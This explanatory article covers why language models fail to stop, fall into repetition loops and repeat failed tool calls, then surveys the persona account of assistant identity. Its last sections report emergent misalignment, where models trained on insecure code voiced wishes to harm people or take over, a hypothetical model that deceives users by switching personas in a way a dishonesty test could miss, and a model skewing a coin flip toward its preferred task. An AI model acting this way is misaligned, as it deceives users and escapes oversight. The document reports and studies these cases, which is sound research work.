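About 60 percent of the additions started with the marker that opens a new web document in Baidu's training data. The end-of-document token was correctly placed in the data and made up 0.1 percent of all tokens, but the training code left it out of the loss. By the formula above, its score could only go down. The team repeated the run with the same data and settings but included this token in the loss. The share of correct answers with extra text fell from 63 to 0.3 percent, and the BBH score rose to 66.44. The share of replies that began with the correct answer hardly changed.

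This is the best-controlled evidence available on why replies run on, because only one thing changed between the two runs. It also shows that an end-of-document token can serve as an end-of-turn token when the output is a short answer in a familiar test format. In an open conversation, it is much less clear where the document ends. Baidu's data also included machine-written text, and Li and colleagues don't say how much of it was in question-and-answer form.

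Missing the stopping point can also lead a model to copy its prompt. *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (2022) trained models to write the missing piece between two passages and then produce an end token. If a model failed to produce the token and began copying the second passage, it could continue the pattern and repeat the prompt indefinitely, which happened with large models too.

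### How instruction tuning times the ending

Instruction tuning counts the end-of-turn token toward the loss, so a 200-token response trains the network to continue at 200 positions and to stop at one. The example responses differ in length and subject, but they all end once they have done what the request asked. The network therefore learns to make the probability of stopping depend on whether the response has done so, because neither a fixed probability nor a fixed length would fit the examples.

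Suppose a tuned model has a 0.01 percent chance of stopping at each token before the answer is complete and a 95 percent chance once it is. The table compares this model with one that has a constant 0.5 percent chance of stopping at each token, for a request whose complete answer takes 200 tokens.

| Outcome | Constant chance | Chance that depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ends before the answer is complete | 63% | 2% |
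| Ends as soon as the answer is complete | 0.2% | 93% |
| Runs past the complete answer | 37% | 5% |

If the end token has a probability of 95 percent when the answer is complete, the model also stops there reliably with a top-p of 0.9 or a temperature near zero. These settings can prevent it from stopping when the probability is low. With a top-p of 0.9, the software discards an end token with a probability of 0.5 percent whenever likelier tokens already add up to 90 percent, so the model cannot stop at that point. At a temperature near zero, the model stops only where the end token is the most likely one. Lowering the temperature to make a base model more sensible may therefore also make its replies longer.

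Learning to end a chat reply does not seem to fully teach a model when to stop in other formats. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) studied code completion in an editor, where a model fills a gap between two pieces of code. They mainly used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, and trained it further on examples that ended exactly where the gap did. To separate stopping from content, they also scored only the first lines of each output. They report that the extra training improved both the model's code and its ability to stop in the right place.

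A poorly designed template can train a model to stop too soon. *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024) tested the Zephyr template, which puts an end-of-sequence token after the user's message as well as after the assistant's. The model did worse on tasks that required writing text. The paper's explanation is that the extra token made the model more likely to produce another one before finishing its reply.

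When a vocabulary has both kinds of end token, the serving software must also be set to stop at the right one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a post-trained model that writes in blocks of 64 tokens instead of strictly from left to right. It sometimes filled an entire block with end-of-sequence tokens. The developers set that token's score to minus infinity, so the model could not choose it, and used the end-of-turn token to end the reply. With an ordinary model, the usual mistake is to have the software stop only at the end-of-document token, so generation continues past the model's end-of-turn token into an invented turn.

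### Measured rates of running on

The comparison by Cheng and colleagues gives the broadest count of replies that don't end. They capped each rollout at 4,000 tokens, sampled at a temperature of 1, and recorded the share that reached the cap without an end token. Each figure below comes from 10,000 rollouts.

| Model and version | Mathematics | Stories | Coding | Sentence completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
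| Qwen3-8B, base | 0.73% | 0.05% | 0.08% | 3.13% |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 0% | 0% | 0.04% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 1.05% | 3.25% | 0.95% | 1.74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained | 0.12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B, base | 0.36% | 0.66% | 4.32% | 1.19% |
| Gemma-3-12B, post-trained | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In total, 1,751 of 120,000 base rollouts reached the limit, compared with 16 of 120,000 post-trained ones. That is more than a hundred times as many, but still only 1.5 percent of base rollouts. Base replies in this experiment were usually shorter than post-trained ones. For these models and prompts, irrelevant or very brief replies were probably a more common problem than endless ones.

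The long replies are nevertheless far too frequent for the chance of stopping to be constant. At 0.5 percent per token, only about two replies in a billion would pass 4,000 tokens. Some rollouts must therefore enter stretches of text where the chance of stopping is close to zero, as it would be in a repetition loop. A 1.5 percent failure rate can also be expensive for an operator. If the other replies average 200 tokens and the limit is 4,000, the failed rollouts would use about 30 percent as many tokens as all the others combined.

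A 4,000-token limit also misses many run-ons that a user would notice. A model that answers in 50 tokens, invents five more questions and then ends still counts as a success. At Baidu, the average addition was only a few hundred characters long and still ruined the answer. Benchmarks often hide such text. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* that most coding benchmarks clean up a model's output before running it. This makes scores comparable, but it removes surplus code, stray special tokens and explanations that a programmer would see in the editor.

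Base models can also end too soon on long tasks. *LIFEBench* (2025) tested whether models write to a requested length. It included the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, prompted with examples of the task. These models sometimes stopped early or refused outright, and they did worse than their post-trained counterparts when asked for 8,192 words. The paper concludes that both problems begin in pretraining. The early endings fit that explanation, since pretraining documents are mostly short and few run past 8,000 words. The refusals are less likely to come from ordinary documents and may instead come from chatbot transcripts or instruction data in the pretraining text.

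Post-training makes endless replies rare but doesn't eliminate them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes how Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, a post-trained reasoning model, responded to a prompt with no clear question. It wrote that it should ask for clarification, then produced more than 19,000 further tokens of analysis and stopped only at the limit. In another case, a Qwen3.5 model settled on a simple request for clarification, labelled it as final, and kept returning to the same ending. These are selected extremes, so they don't give a rate for everyday use. They show that a model can produce a suitable answer, and even text announcing that it is finished, without producing the token that ends the reply.

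### Stop sequences

A stop sequence moves the decision to end from the model to the software. The procedure is the same in most serving programs:

1. The operator picks a string that should not occur inside a reply, such as a line break followed by "Q:", and sends it with the prompt.
2. After each new token, the software converts the output to text and looks for the string at the end. It compares text because the same characters can result from different sequences of tokens.
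3. If the output ends with only the first part of the string, such as the line break, software that displays text as it arrives holds that part back until the next token shows whether the match continues.
4. When the whole string has appeared, the software halts generation, removes the string and returns the text before it.

If the prompt uses the quiz layout to ask for the capital of France, a base model might produce "Paris." and then a new line with "Q: What is the capital of Spain?" The software stops the output at "Q:", so the user sees only "Paris."

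Cutting the text afterwards gives the same visible result but uses more compute. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) tested language models on questions from the American bar exam. Before training on exam questions, Llama 2 answered the given question and then wrote new ones, with answer options, until it reached the token limit. A script removed everything from the next "Question:" onwards. Training on exam questions made the model less likely to continue past its answer.

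Both methods depend on a recognizable marker between the answer and the text that follows it. In the Baidu results, about 60 percent of the additions began with the token that opens a web document, so a stop sequence for that token would have removed them. Roughly a quarter of the correct answers would still have had extra text, compared with 0.3 percent when the training signal was restored. An operator could add more stop sequences, but a base model can continue in many other ways, such as with "Question 2", "Exercise", a copyright notice or the first line of a new article.

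Some continuations have no distinctive marker for a stop sequence to match. In Lambert's example, only a comma separates George W. Bush from the governor of Florida, and stopping at commas would cut off most ordinary sentences. The anime review that followed Shimo4228's greeting is even harder to deal with because no part of it was a reply, so no cut would leave anything worth keeping.

A stop marker can also occur in a good answer. If a teacher asks for ten practice questions in the quiz layout, stopping at "Q:" returns an empty reply or a single line of introduction. Stopping at "Jerry" would have repaired ANIMA's greeting but also cut short every later reply that used the owner's name. Special tokens avoid this conflict because they don't occur in ordinary text, but they help only if the model produces them, which a base model may never have learned to do.

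Stop sequences can only shorten a reply, so they can't fix the empty outputs after a closing code fence or a reply that breaks off at a colon. Software can ban the end token for a minimum number of steps by giving it the same minus-infinity score as above, but the model then continues the document it was already writing. For Clara's problem, that could mean a longer list of grading rules.

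## Repetition loops

In a repetition loop, the model generates the same span of text over and over, usually until it reaches the length limit. It could still produce its end token, but it assigns that token almost no probability inside a loop. A stop sequence helps only if it occurs in the repeated span.

Base models often loop under greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely token. Mahaut and Franzon took 16,000 sentences from a pretraining corpus, kept the first 50 characters of each, and had a Pythia model continue them with greedy decoding. The model fell into a repeating cycle in 82 percent of cases. Random sampling makes loops rarer. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, had a Llama model continue Wikipedia passages for 200 tokens. Repeated phrases took up most of the text in 26.6 percent of outputs with greedy decoding and in 5.9 percent with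 a top-p of 0.9.

### How a loop starts

A model that has run out of things to add can still repeat text that fits. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) created this situation by asking for lists of 25 items when far fewer exist. One list of 25 planets in the solar system began with the eight real ones and continued with Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno. The last four names filled the other twelve places in varying order, and then the model wrote out the request again and started over. On most of the 95 questions, the base model Pythia-12B followed a similar order, giving correct items first, then invented ones, then repeats.

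Training text also contributes to repetition, because web pages contain many repeated lines. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers sorted text by how repetitive it was and trained GPT-2 models on the different portions. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output.

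Vera Zúñiga's own comparison of similarly sized models trained on the same corpus suggests that the training text alone does not determine how often a model loops. Each model started from 96 random pairs of tokens, always took the most likely next token, and had only the last two tokens as context. Pythia-160M ended up repeating a single token forever from 43 percent of the starts, and GPT-Neo-125M did so from 5 percent. The difference between the two families persisted at larger sizes. The test is narrow because models normally use far more than two tokens of context, and the effect largely disappears as the context widens.

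The copying heads from the previous section seem to drive the repetition once a loop has begun. Mahaut and Franzon compared the copying in their doubled-sequence prompts with loops that arose after ordinary text. Two attention heads in Pythia-1.4B supported the repetition in both cases. After ordinary text, however, these heads peaked only once the output contained two copies, so something else must have produced the first repeat. The model was also confident from the first cycle. A model that lacks facts therefore doesn't necessarily produce a flat distribution over the next token, and a monitor that looks for low confidence could miss the start of a loop.

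Small changes at the start can prevent a loop. Lee and colleagues found the point where each loop began, replaced the first two tokens with other likely candidates, and let the model continue. Loops fell from 26.6 to 10.8 percent without sampling and from 5.9 to 0.7 percent with it. Their analysis separates the chance of entering a loop, $R$, from the highest chance of staying in it at any one step, $\rho$. If an output counts as a loop only after $\ell$ steps inside one, then:

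$$P(\text{loop}) \le R\,\rho^{\,\ell}$$

With $\ell = 100$, a $\rho$ of 0.99 allows up to 37 percent of entries to become full loops, while a $\rho$ of 0.95 allows only 0.6 percent. A slightly higher chance of leaving at each step can therefore prevent more full loops than a large reduction in entries. Replacing the first two tokens is harder to do during generation, because software can detect a loop only after some text has repeated.

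### How each repetition makes the next more likely

Researchers call this effect self-reinforcement. It results from the same mix of document types that explains why a base model may continue a question instead of answering it. Suppose one training document in a thousand repeats a line forever, and in the rest, each line has a 30 percent chance of repeating the previous one. Before any repetition, the estimated chance of a repeat is about 30 percent. After six repeats, the document is slightly more likely to be the endless kind than the ordinary kind, and the estimate rises to 70 percent. After ten, it is 99.6 percent.

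Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, observed this in small models trained on walks through a graph. In one version of the training data, one walk in a thousand only went back and forth between two points. The longer the trained model had gone back and forth, the closer its probability of turning back again came to 1. In a model trained without those walks, the probability stayed roughly constant.

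*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) measured the rise in eleven post-trained models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. It repeated a sentence up to 200 times and recorded the probability each model gave to the next token in the repetition. The probability climbed steeply over the first few copies and then, in most models, kept rising slowly. After 200 copies, the chance of a token that would break the loop was typically about 1 in 400 in Llama-3.2-3B, the highest of the eleven, and about 1 in 66 million in Gemma-2-9B.

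### Why sampling may not end a loop

As long as a loop continues, the text so far is completely determined, so each probability along the way is a fixed number. If $q_{j,l}$ is the chance that the software picks the $l$-th token of the $j$-th further copy, and the repeated span has $L$ tokens, Chen and Wang's survival formula is:

$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ more copies}) = Q_1 Q_2 \cdots Q_m, \qquad Q_j = q_{j,1}\, q_{j,2} \cdots q_{j,L}$$

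Suppose a loop is ten tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.95. When sampling from the model's full distribution, the probability of completing another copy is $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60, and the probability of completing ten more is about 0.6 percent. The loop would usually end soon, though self-reinforcement makes real loops last longer than this constant probability implies.

With a top-p of 0.9, the same loop never ends. The loop token's probability of 0.95 exceeds that threshold by itself, so the software discards every other token, including the end token, and rescales the loop token's probability to 1. This happens at all ten positions, so the next copy is certain.

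Chen and Wang prove that, for any top-p threshold above one half, a position locks exactly when the probability of the loop token reaches the threshold. Otherwise at least one other token remains available, and the loop can end even if only one position is unlocked. Suppose one of the ten tokens has a probability of 0.85 and its closest rival has 0.10. Top-p then keeps both, and the probability of completing another copy is $0.85/0.95$, or 0.89. The probability of completing ten more copies is 33 percent, although the other nine positions are locked.

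Always picking the top token is stricter still, because it locks every position where the loop token is the most likely one. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect if the software applies it before top-p. With a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, a loop token with an original probability of 0.823 is enough to lock a position. The Transformers library uses this order by default, while llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, applies top-p first. The same settings can therefore produce more loops in one program than in the other.

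In the tests with repeated text, 71 to 100 percent of the repeated spans, depending on the model, were still locked in a loop at the end when sampling used a top-p of 0.9. None were locked when sampling used the full distribution. The experimenters had created these loops, so the percentages don't measure how often a model enters one on its own.

Removing top-p doesn't solve the problem in practice. Chen and Wang also had models write JSON, tables, lists and other structured text, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. At a temperature of 0.6 without any truncation, 53 of 360 outputs from Qwen3-4B still looped until they reached the limit, compared with 59 under its recommended settings. When the tokens that would end a loop have tiny probabilities, the model is unlikely to sample one within a few thousand tokens. Raising the temperature to 1 reduced the count to 24 for Qwen3-4B and from 40 to 0 for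 Llama-3.1-8B, but Llama then produced only 47 percent of the requested items, down from 65 percent.

### Penalties and their costs

If a repetition penalty subtracts at most $D$ from any token's score before sampling, it can only raise the probability at which a position locks. For a top-p threshold $p$, every position still locks where the loop token's original probability satisfies:

$$q \ge \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p} + D\right)$$

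With a top-p of 0.9, penalties of 1, 2 and 3 raise the locking point to 0.961, 0.985 and 0.9945. In the ten-token example, a penalty of 1 reduces the loop token's probability from 0.95 to about 0.87, so the sampler can pick a different token and leave the loop. If the loop repeats a few more times and self-reinforcement raises the token's probability before the penalty above 0.961, the sampler can again pick only the loop token.

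Several common settings have this weakness. A presence penalty subtracts the same amount from any token that has already appeared. At a strength of 1, it left at least 77 percent of the repeated spans locked in ten of the eleven models. A frequency penalty subtracts more with each occurrence, but some programs count only the last 64 tokens by default, which caps the penalty. When the count covered the whole text, no span stayed locked. But that version also penalizes commas, field names and anything else that a good answer often needs. Even at a low strength of 0.1, it reduced the share of requested items that Llama-3.1-8B produced from 66 to 43 percent.

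DRY, short for "don't repeat yourself", penalizes repeated sequences instead of single tokens. If the last $M$ tokens match an earlier passage, DRY's default settings subtract $0.8 \times 1.75^{M-2}$ from the score of the token that came next in that passage. The penalty is 1.4 for a three-token match and about 70 for a ten-token match, which is enough to break almost any loop.

To protect formatting, however, DRY ends a match at every line break, colon, quotation mark and asterisk. JSON and short list entries are full of these, so matches stay short and the penalty stays small. DRY is therefore weakest in structured output, where loops are most common. When Chen and Wang inserted a colon after every six tokens in repeated sentences, 61 percent of the locked spans stayed locked under DRY, compared with only 0.2 percent when they inserted one after every eight.

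It also interferes with repetition that a task requires. A mathematical derivation repeats expressions, and DRY starts to penalize them after a few matching tokens. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K and on MATH-500, which has harder problems.

| Model and test | Recommended settings | With DRY | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4 | 91.9 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0 | 68.8 | 14.2 |
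| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4 | 78.3 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2 | 38.8 | 11.4 |

In one case, Qwen3-4B derived the correct answer, $(a+5)(b+2)$, and then wrote $(a+5)(a+2)$ as its final result. Success at repeating a text word for word fell more, from above 90 percent to about 10 percent. DRY's developers found almost no loss on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a shorter look-back of 1,024 tokens. With that look-back, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500 was still 9.2 percentage points lower than without DRY, so model size or problem difficulty probably explains part of the difference between the two results.

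Chen and Wang propose penalizing a continuation according to how many times it has already followed the same 24 tokens, whatever punctuation those tokens contain. The penalty starts with the third occurrence and triples with each further one, so it eventually outweighs the high probability the model assigns to continuing the loop. When this penalty replaced DRY's rule, accuracy stayed within about one point of that achieved with the recommended settings on all four tests. Only one of 1,800 structured outputs from five models kept looping until it reached the length limit. Models still did worse on tasks that required exact copying than they did with no penalty.

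The older multiplicative repetition penalty divides the positive scores of tokens that have already appeared and multiplies the negative ones. At a mild strength of 1.1 over 4,096 tokens, it cut the number of Qwen3-4B outputs that looped to the limit from 59 to 22 and raised the share of valid JSON from 27 to 51 percent. But a strong penalty can do serious damage, as Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* with Gemma 4 E4B, a small post-trained model from Google.

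A repetition penalty is meant to prevent endless output, but at a strength of 1.3 it caused 22 of 30 attempts at one Rust programming task to run to the length limit, with steadily worse syntax. The program had to call `writeln!` many times, and once the penalty had lowered its score, the model wrote `writable!`, which doesn't exist. Refusals changed in the same way, from "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". At 1.15 the code was unaffected, and the largest Gemma 4 model had no trouble with the Rust task even at 1.3. Operators would need to test a penalty on their own model and workload, including tasks that require repetition.

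### Does post-training prevent loops?

Teeple blamed ANIMA's loop on the lack of preference training. The most direct evidence on this kind of claim comes from Ivgi and colleagues, who compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, OLMo and Pythia on their list questions. The tuned models generally repeated fewer items and invented more. Larger models and models with more pretraining also repeated less and invented more than weaker ones, so a base model can become less repetitive without post-training. Pythia-6.9B, for example, mostly repeated itself early in pretraining and did so less as training went on.

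Less repetition was therefore not always an improvement. Readers can more easily spot the problem in a list that names Vesta four times than in a list of 25 plausible but false entries. Raising the temperature of Pythia-12B also reduced repeats, but it led to more invented items and fewer correct ones. Some of the difference between the tuned and base models arose because the tuned models ended their lists early more often. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the study counts repeated facts, not endless loops.

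Reasoning models, which are post-trained to write out long step-by-step work before answering, can also loop. This work often restates facts, goes back and starts again. Pipis and colleagues gave nine reasoning models problems from AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics contest. They counted an output as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Without random sampling, all nine models looped on some problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 looped in 76 percent of its outputs, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37 percent.

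Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, two related chat models without this reasoning training, barely looped. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct did loop, though less than their reasoning counterparts. Output limits may have affected this comparison, because a longer output gives a model more chances to enter a loop. Phi-4 could write up to 14,000 tokens and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct only 3,000, while the other two chat models and the reasoning models could write up to 30,000.

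Pipis and colleagues attribute the loops mainly to imperfect learning. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, was trained on the outputs of QwQ-32B but looped on 30 percent of its attempts, compared with 4 percent for its teacher. If it had copied its teacher's distribution exactly, it would have looped at the same rate.

To show how a learning error can produce a loop, the team trained small models on a graph with five branches. In the training records, a walker at the fork took the correct branch 70 percent of the time and returned to the start 30 percent of the time. A model that can't tell which branch is correct splits the 70 percent evenly among all five, giving each 14 percent. Returning to the start is then the most likely single choice, even though the walker usually moved on in the training records, so a model that always takes the most likely choice will go back every time.

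The trained model behaved similarly. Without sampling, it reached the right endpoint in 5 percent of attempts, while guessing a branch would have succeeded in 20 percent. In a reasoning model, restating a known fact could correspond to returning to the start, and the next step of a proof could correspond to the branch that is hard to identify. OpenThinker3-1.5B fits this account, since it looped on 51 percent of attempts at the hardest problems and 13 percent at the easiest.

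Higher temperatures reduced looping in every reasoning model tested, but they did not correct what the models had failed to learn. In a version of the graph task where walkers sometimes tried wrong branches, the model at a temperature of 1 took 67 steps on average, versus 25 for a perfect learner. Reinforcement learning did not clearly reduce looping, since Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which had some, looped about as often as Phi-4-reasoning, which had none.

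Ordinary requests can also set off loops in recent post-trained models. In Chen and Wang's tests under recommended settings, 21 percent of Qwen3-4B's structured outputs contained a loop, compared with 0 percent of its prose outputs. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 16 and 7 percent. Lazaridis and colleagues found that the smallest Gemma 4 model looped in 7 of 8 attempts to list the 88 constellations. In one of these loops, entries 48 to 88 were correctly numbered but all read "Volans". This was a looser kind of repetition because the numbers changed, much as the wording changed slightly in the ANIMA loop.

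Post-training therefore doesn't reliably prevent loops. Instruction tuning probably reduces them in ordinary chat, partly because replies end sooner, but training on long reasoning can bring them back. There is little evidence from matched comparisons of base and post-trained models. Cheng and colleagues counted endless replies but didn't separate loops from other text that ran to the limit. Chen and Wang, Pipis and colleagues, and Lazaridis and colleagues didn't test base versions, so their results can't show how much more a base model would loop under the same settings. None of these studies made the stage-by-stage count that would test Teeple's explanation.

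### Agents that repeat a failed call

An agent can also loop by repeating an action. When a tool call fails, most harnesses add the call and its error message to the transcript and ask the model to continue. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested whether six small instruction-tuned models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) then avoid repeating the failed call. The models worked in a simulated office with twelve tools for handling files, contacts, calendars and the like.

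Recording the failure made every model more likely to write the same call again. The odds of each token in the call rose about 2.8-fold on average. Among four possible calls for the same step, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 6 to 54 percent. When the software always chose the most likely token, the models reproduced the failed call exactly in 19 percent of cases, compared with none before the failure.

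Gumaan then replaced the error message with "Call recorded.", which doesn't reveal whether the call worked. This separates the effect of having the call in the transcript from that of learning that it failed. The call's presence accounted for 83 percent of the increase. In the largest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the log-probability of the failed call rose by 13.9, with 11.7 coming from the call's presence and 2.2 from the error message. More detailed error messages made no clear difference, but messages that quoted the failed call made repetition slightly more likely. A second failure of the same call increased the probability further.

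An instruction not to repeat failed calls had almost no effect on that probability. The instruction leaves the failed call in the transcript, where the model can still copy it. Gumaan also ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on 24 tasks under different harnesses, with the most probable token chosen at each step.

| What the harness did after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failed call |
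|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and error message | 42% | 31% |
| Also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| Replaced the call with a short description of the error | 33% | 16% |
| Deleted the failed step | 33% | 80% |
| Kept the call but blocked the model from writing it again | 42% | 8% |
| Used the description and blocked the call | 33% | 7% |

The fall from 31 to 24 percent with the instruction could easily be chance, given only 24 tasks. The instruction did help the agent solve more tasks, but the experiment doesn't show why. Deleting the failed step led to the most repetition because it restored the exact prompt that had produced the mistake, and a model that always takes the top token will then make the same mistake again. Deleting the step might work better with random sampling.

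Blocking the repeated call reduced repetition the most, but the model did not solve any more tasks. In one run, it kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument, so the new call was different but no better. The model also wrote ordinary prose in 18 percent of the steps where the harness required a call, and changing the transcript would probably not fix this.

These models are far smaller than those in most current agents, and within each model family the effect was weaker in the larger version. Gumaan's trend line reaches zero anywhere from 20 to 79 billion parameters depending on which model is left out, so an operator can't use it to predict the size at which the problem disappears. The study included no base models, but they have the same copying circuits and less training in responding to errors, so a base model of similar size would probably repeat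 failed calls at least as often.

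## Identity, refusals and stated beliefs

When asked about itself, ANIMA's base model gave a stock denial of being alive, although its prompt described a particular agent. A base model has no settled character to answer from. It has learned to predict text by a vast range of people, fictional characters and machines, and it continues as whichever speaker the prompt makes likely. Many researchers think post-training makes one of these existing personas the default, rather than building the assistant from nothing.

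### Many personas and one default

The pseudonymous writer janus gave an influential early account of this view in the 2022 essay "Simulators", which separates a language model from the characters it can simulate. In 2025 nostalgebraist, also pseudonymous, applied the view to chatbots in "the void" and argued that developers had asked models to play an assistant character they had barely described. *LLMs roleplay characters*, written for general readers, similarly says that the first proper chatbot had no training data about the character it was supposed to play. The model had to fill in whatever the developers left out from text about other speakers.

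In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic credit both writers and claim no originality, but they name the idea and collect the evidence for it. To illustrate the starting point, they gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a story in which Linda wants a reference from her former colleague David, who secretly wants the same job. The model continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. Predicting that development requires some representation of what each character knows and wants, and the same skill can produce a helpful assistant's next line.

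*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics of one speaker that persist across documents, such as values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has one persona, because the persona and the situation together predict the text. The earlier formula for a blend over kinds of document therefore also applies to speakers, with the character $c$ replacing the kind of document $d$.

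On this account, a training example with request $x$ and response $y$ works as evidence about who the assistant is:

$$P(c \mid x, y) = \frac{P(c \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, c)}{P(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose 1 percent of the characters a model might play are malicious. A malicious character puts a security flaw in half of the programs it writes, while other characters do so in 2 percent. One flawed program raises the probability that the character is malicious from 1 to 20 percent, and a second raises it to 86 percent. Real models have shown a similar effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment. After training on programs with unrequested security flaws, they expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world.

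The formula also explains why adding requests for insecure code to the training examples can prevent the effect. A helpful character would also write insecure code if the user asked for it, so the example is not evidence of malice and the share stays at 1 percent. Marks and colleagues report that models trained on the same programs with such requests added did not become broadly misaligned.

### Evidence that the assistant draws on older characters

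The clearest evidence comes from cases where training a model on one subject also changes its answers on others. A model trained to use archaic bird names also gave 38 as the number of US states, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. The bird names don't refer to the number of states, but a person who uses them is more likely to be living at that time.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models only on third-person stories about human characters, and the characters' traits could still transfer to the assistant. The assistant does not appear in the stories, so they contain no direct evidence about what it is like. The transfer therefore suggests that a model represents the assistant and human characters in overlapping ways.

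Measurements of internal activations suggest the same thing. Marks and colleagues describe work that found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much the current speaker resembles an AI assistant. In post-trained models, the assistant lies at one extreme of this axis, near helpful human professionals. The axis also exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent such human characters. Post-training does add new features, but in one comparison fewer than 1 percent of the features researchers identified were specific to the post-trained model. Such features often relate to refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions, or the tokens of the chat template.

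*Whether, Not Which* (2026) offers weaker support for the persona account. Its classifiers identified emotion from the activations of base models as accurately as from those of instruction-tuned models, which the paper presents as confirmation. But any model that predicts human writing well would need to represent emotion, whether or not post-training later selects a persona.

The assistant persona also depends on format. Without chat markup, Claude Opus 4.6 treated "Please write me a poem about cats" as a line in a programming notebook and completed the rest of the file. Even inside the chat format, Claude Opus 4.5 continued a Python script when the user message contained only the unfilled placeholder `{prompt}`. A post-trained model can therefore produce text typical of a base model if an operator's harness fails to fill in a template.

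Another experiment suggests that post-training also affects what a model writes outside the assistant's turn. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that promised one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the message from the point where the user announces the result. One task was a probability problem of a kind the model tends to choose, and the other was a seriously harmful programming request. The model wrote "heads", which led to the probability problem, 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Across 50 versions, with the tasks switched between heads and tails, it consistently favored the result that led to the preferred task, while its base model usually gave each result about 50 percent. If post-training had changed only the assistant's character, the post-trained model should also have given the two results roughly even odds.

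### Objections to the persona account

A reader commenting on *The persona selection model* objects that its supporters could have explained the opposite results just as easily. The reader argues that most people who write insecure code are careless, so if training on such code had left models harmless, that would also have seemed to support the theory. The reader asks for "surprising forward predictions" instead. A reply says that the training examples look far more deliberate than ordinary mistakes, and that the theory predicts only that the model becomes more malicious than it was before training, not that it becomes mostly malicious.

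The earlier calculation is consistent with both points. If 20 percent of the possible characters are careless and write flawed programs as often as the malicious ones do, one flawed program raises the careless share to 83 percent and the malicious share to only 4 percent. Further programs raise the malicious share to at most about 5 percent, which is still several times its starting value. This fits the reply's observation that broadly malicious answers remain rare in these models. It also supports the critic, because the prediction depends heavily on shares that nobody has measured. The bird names are harder to dismiss, as the critic concedes.

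*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning outperform larger, older models because they do something other than simulate a persona, so a theory of personas shouldn't be expected to cover them. Another commenter on the Anthropic post predicts that enough reinforcement learning will erase the distinction between the assistant and the model that plays it. Marks and colleagues accept that larger-scale post-training gives other mechanisms more room to develop. Their impression, which they do not present as a measurement, is that the persona account did not become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

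They also give an example of behavior that no persona would explain. Suppose a base model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer then trains the model to answer questions well but deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the product deceives its users although neither character is lying, and a test for dishonest personas could miss the deception.

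Marks and colleagues leave open how much the persona account explains. The views they consider range from a network that has its own goals and only acts as the assistant to one that works like an operating system on which the assistant runs. The coin-flip results are evidence against the simplest version of the operating-system view, in which a post-trained model still only predicts text, but they can't show where the preference resides.

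When a base model replaces an instruction-tuned one, the prompt has to select one of the many personas available, which post-training would otherwise have done. Post-training also makes this selection imperfectly. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* warns that the assistant may combine fragments of many speakers, including values that its developers never intended.

### Why a written self-description may not hold

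A system prompt that describes an agent gives a base model evidence about the speaker, but the model's answers also depend on what it learned in pretraining. Suppose the pretraining text contains 200 passages in which an AI talks about itself in stock phrases for every one in which it reports only measurable facts, and ANIMA's description is 20 times as likely to appear before a factual answer as before a stock one. The stock answer is then still ten times as likely. A more detailed prompt would make the factual answer more likely, and so would sample answers in the desired style, since they show how the agent talks as well as what it is.

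These numbers are invented, but experiments show that text about AI systems can influence how a model behaves when it plays an AI system. Researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of "an assistant named Pangolin responds in German." When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. In a 2026 experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining data made the resulting assistant behave worse, and descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

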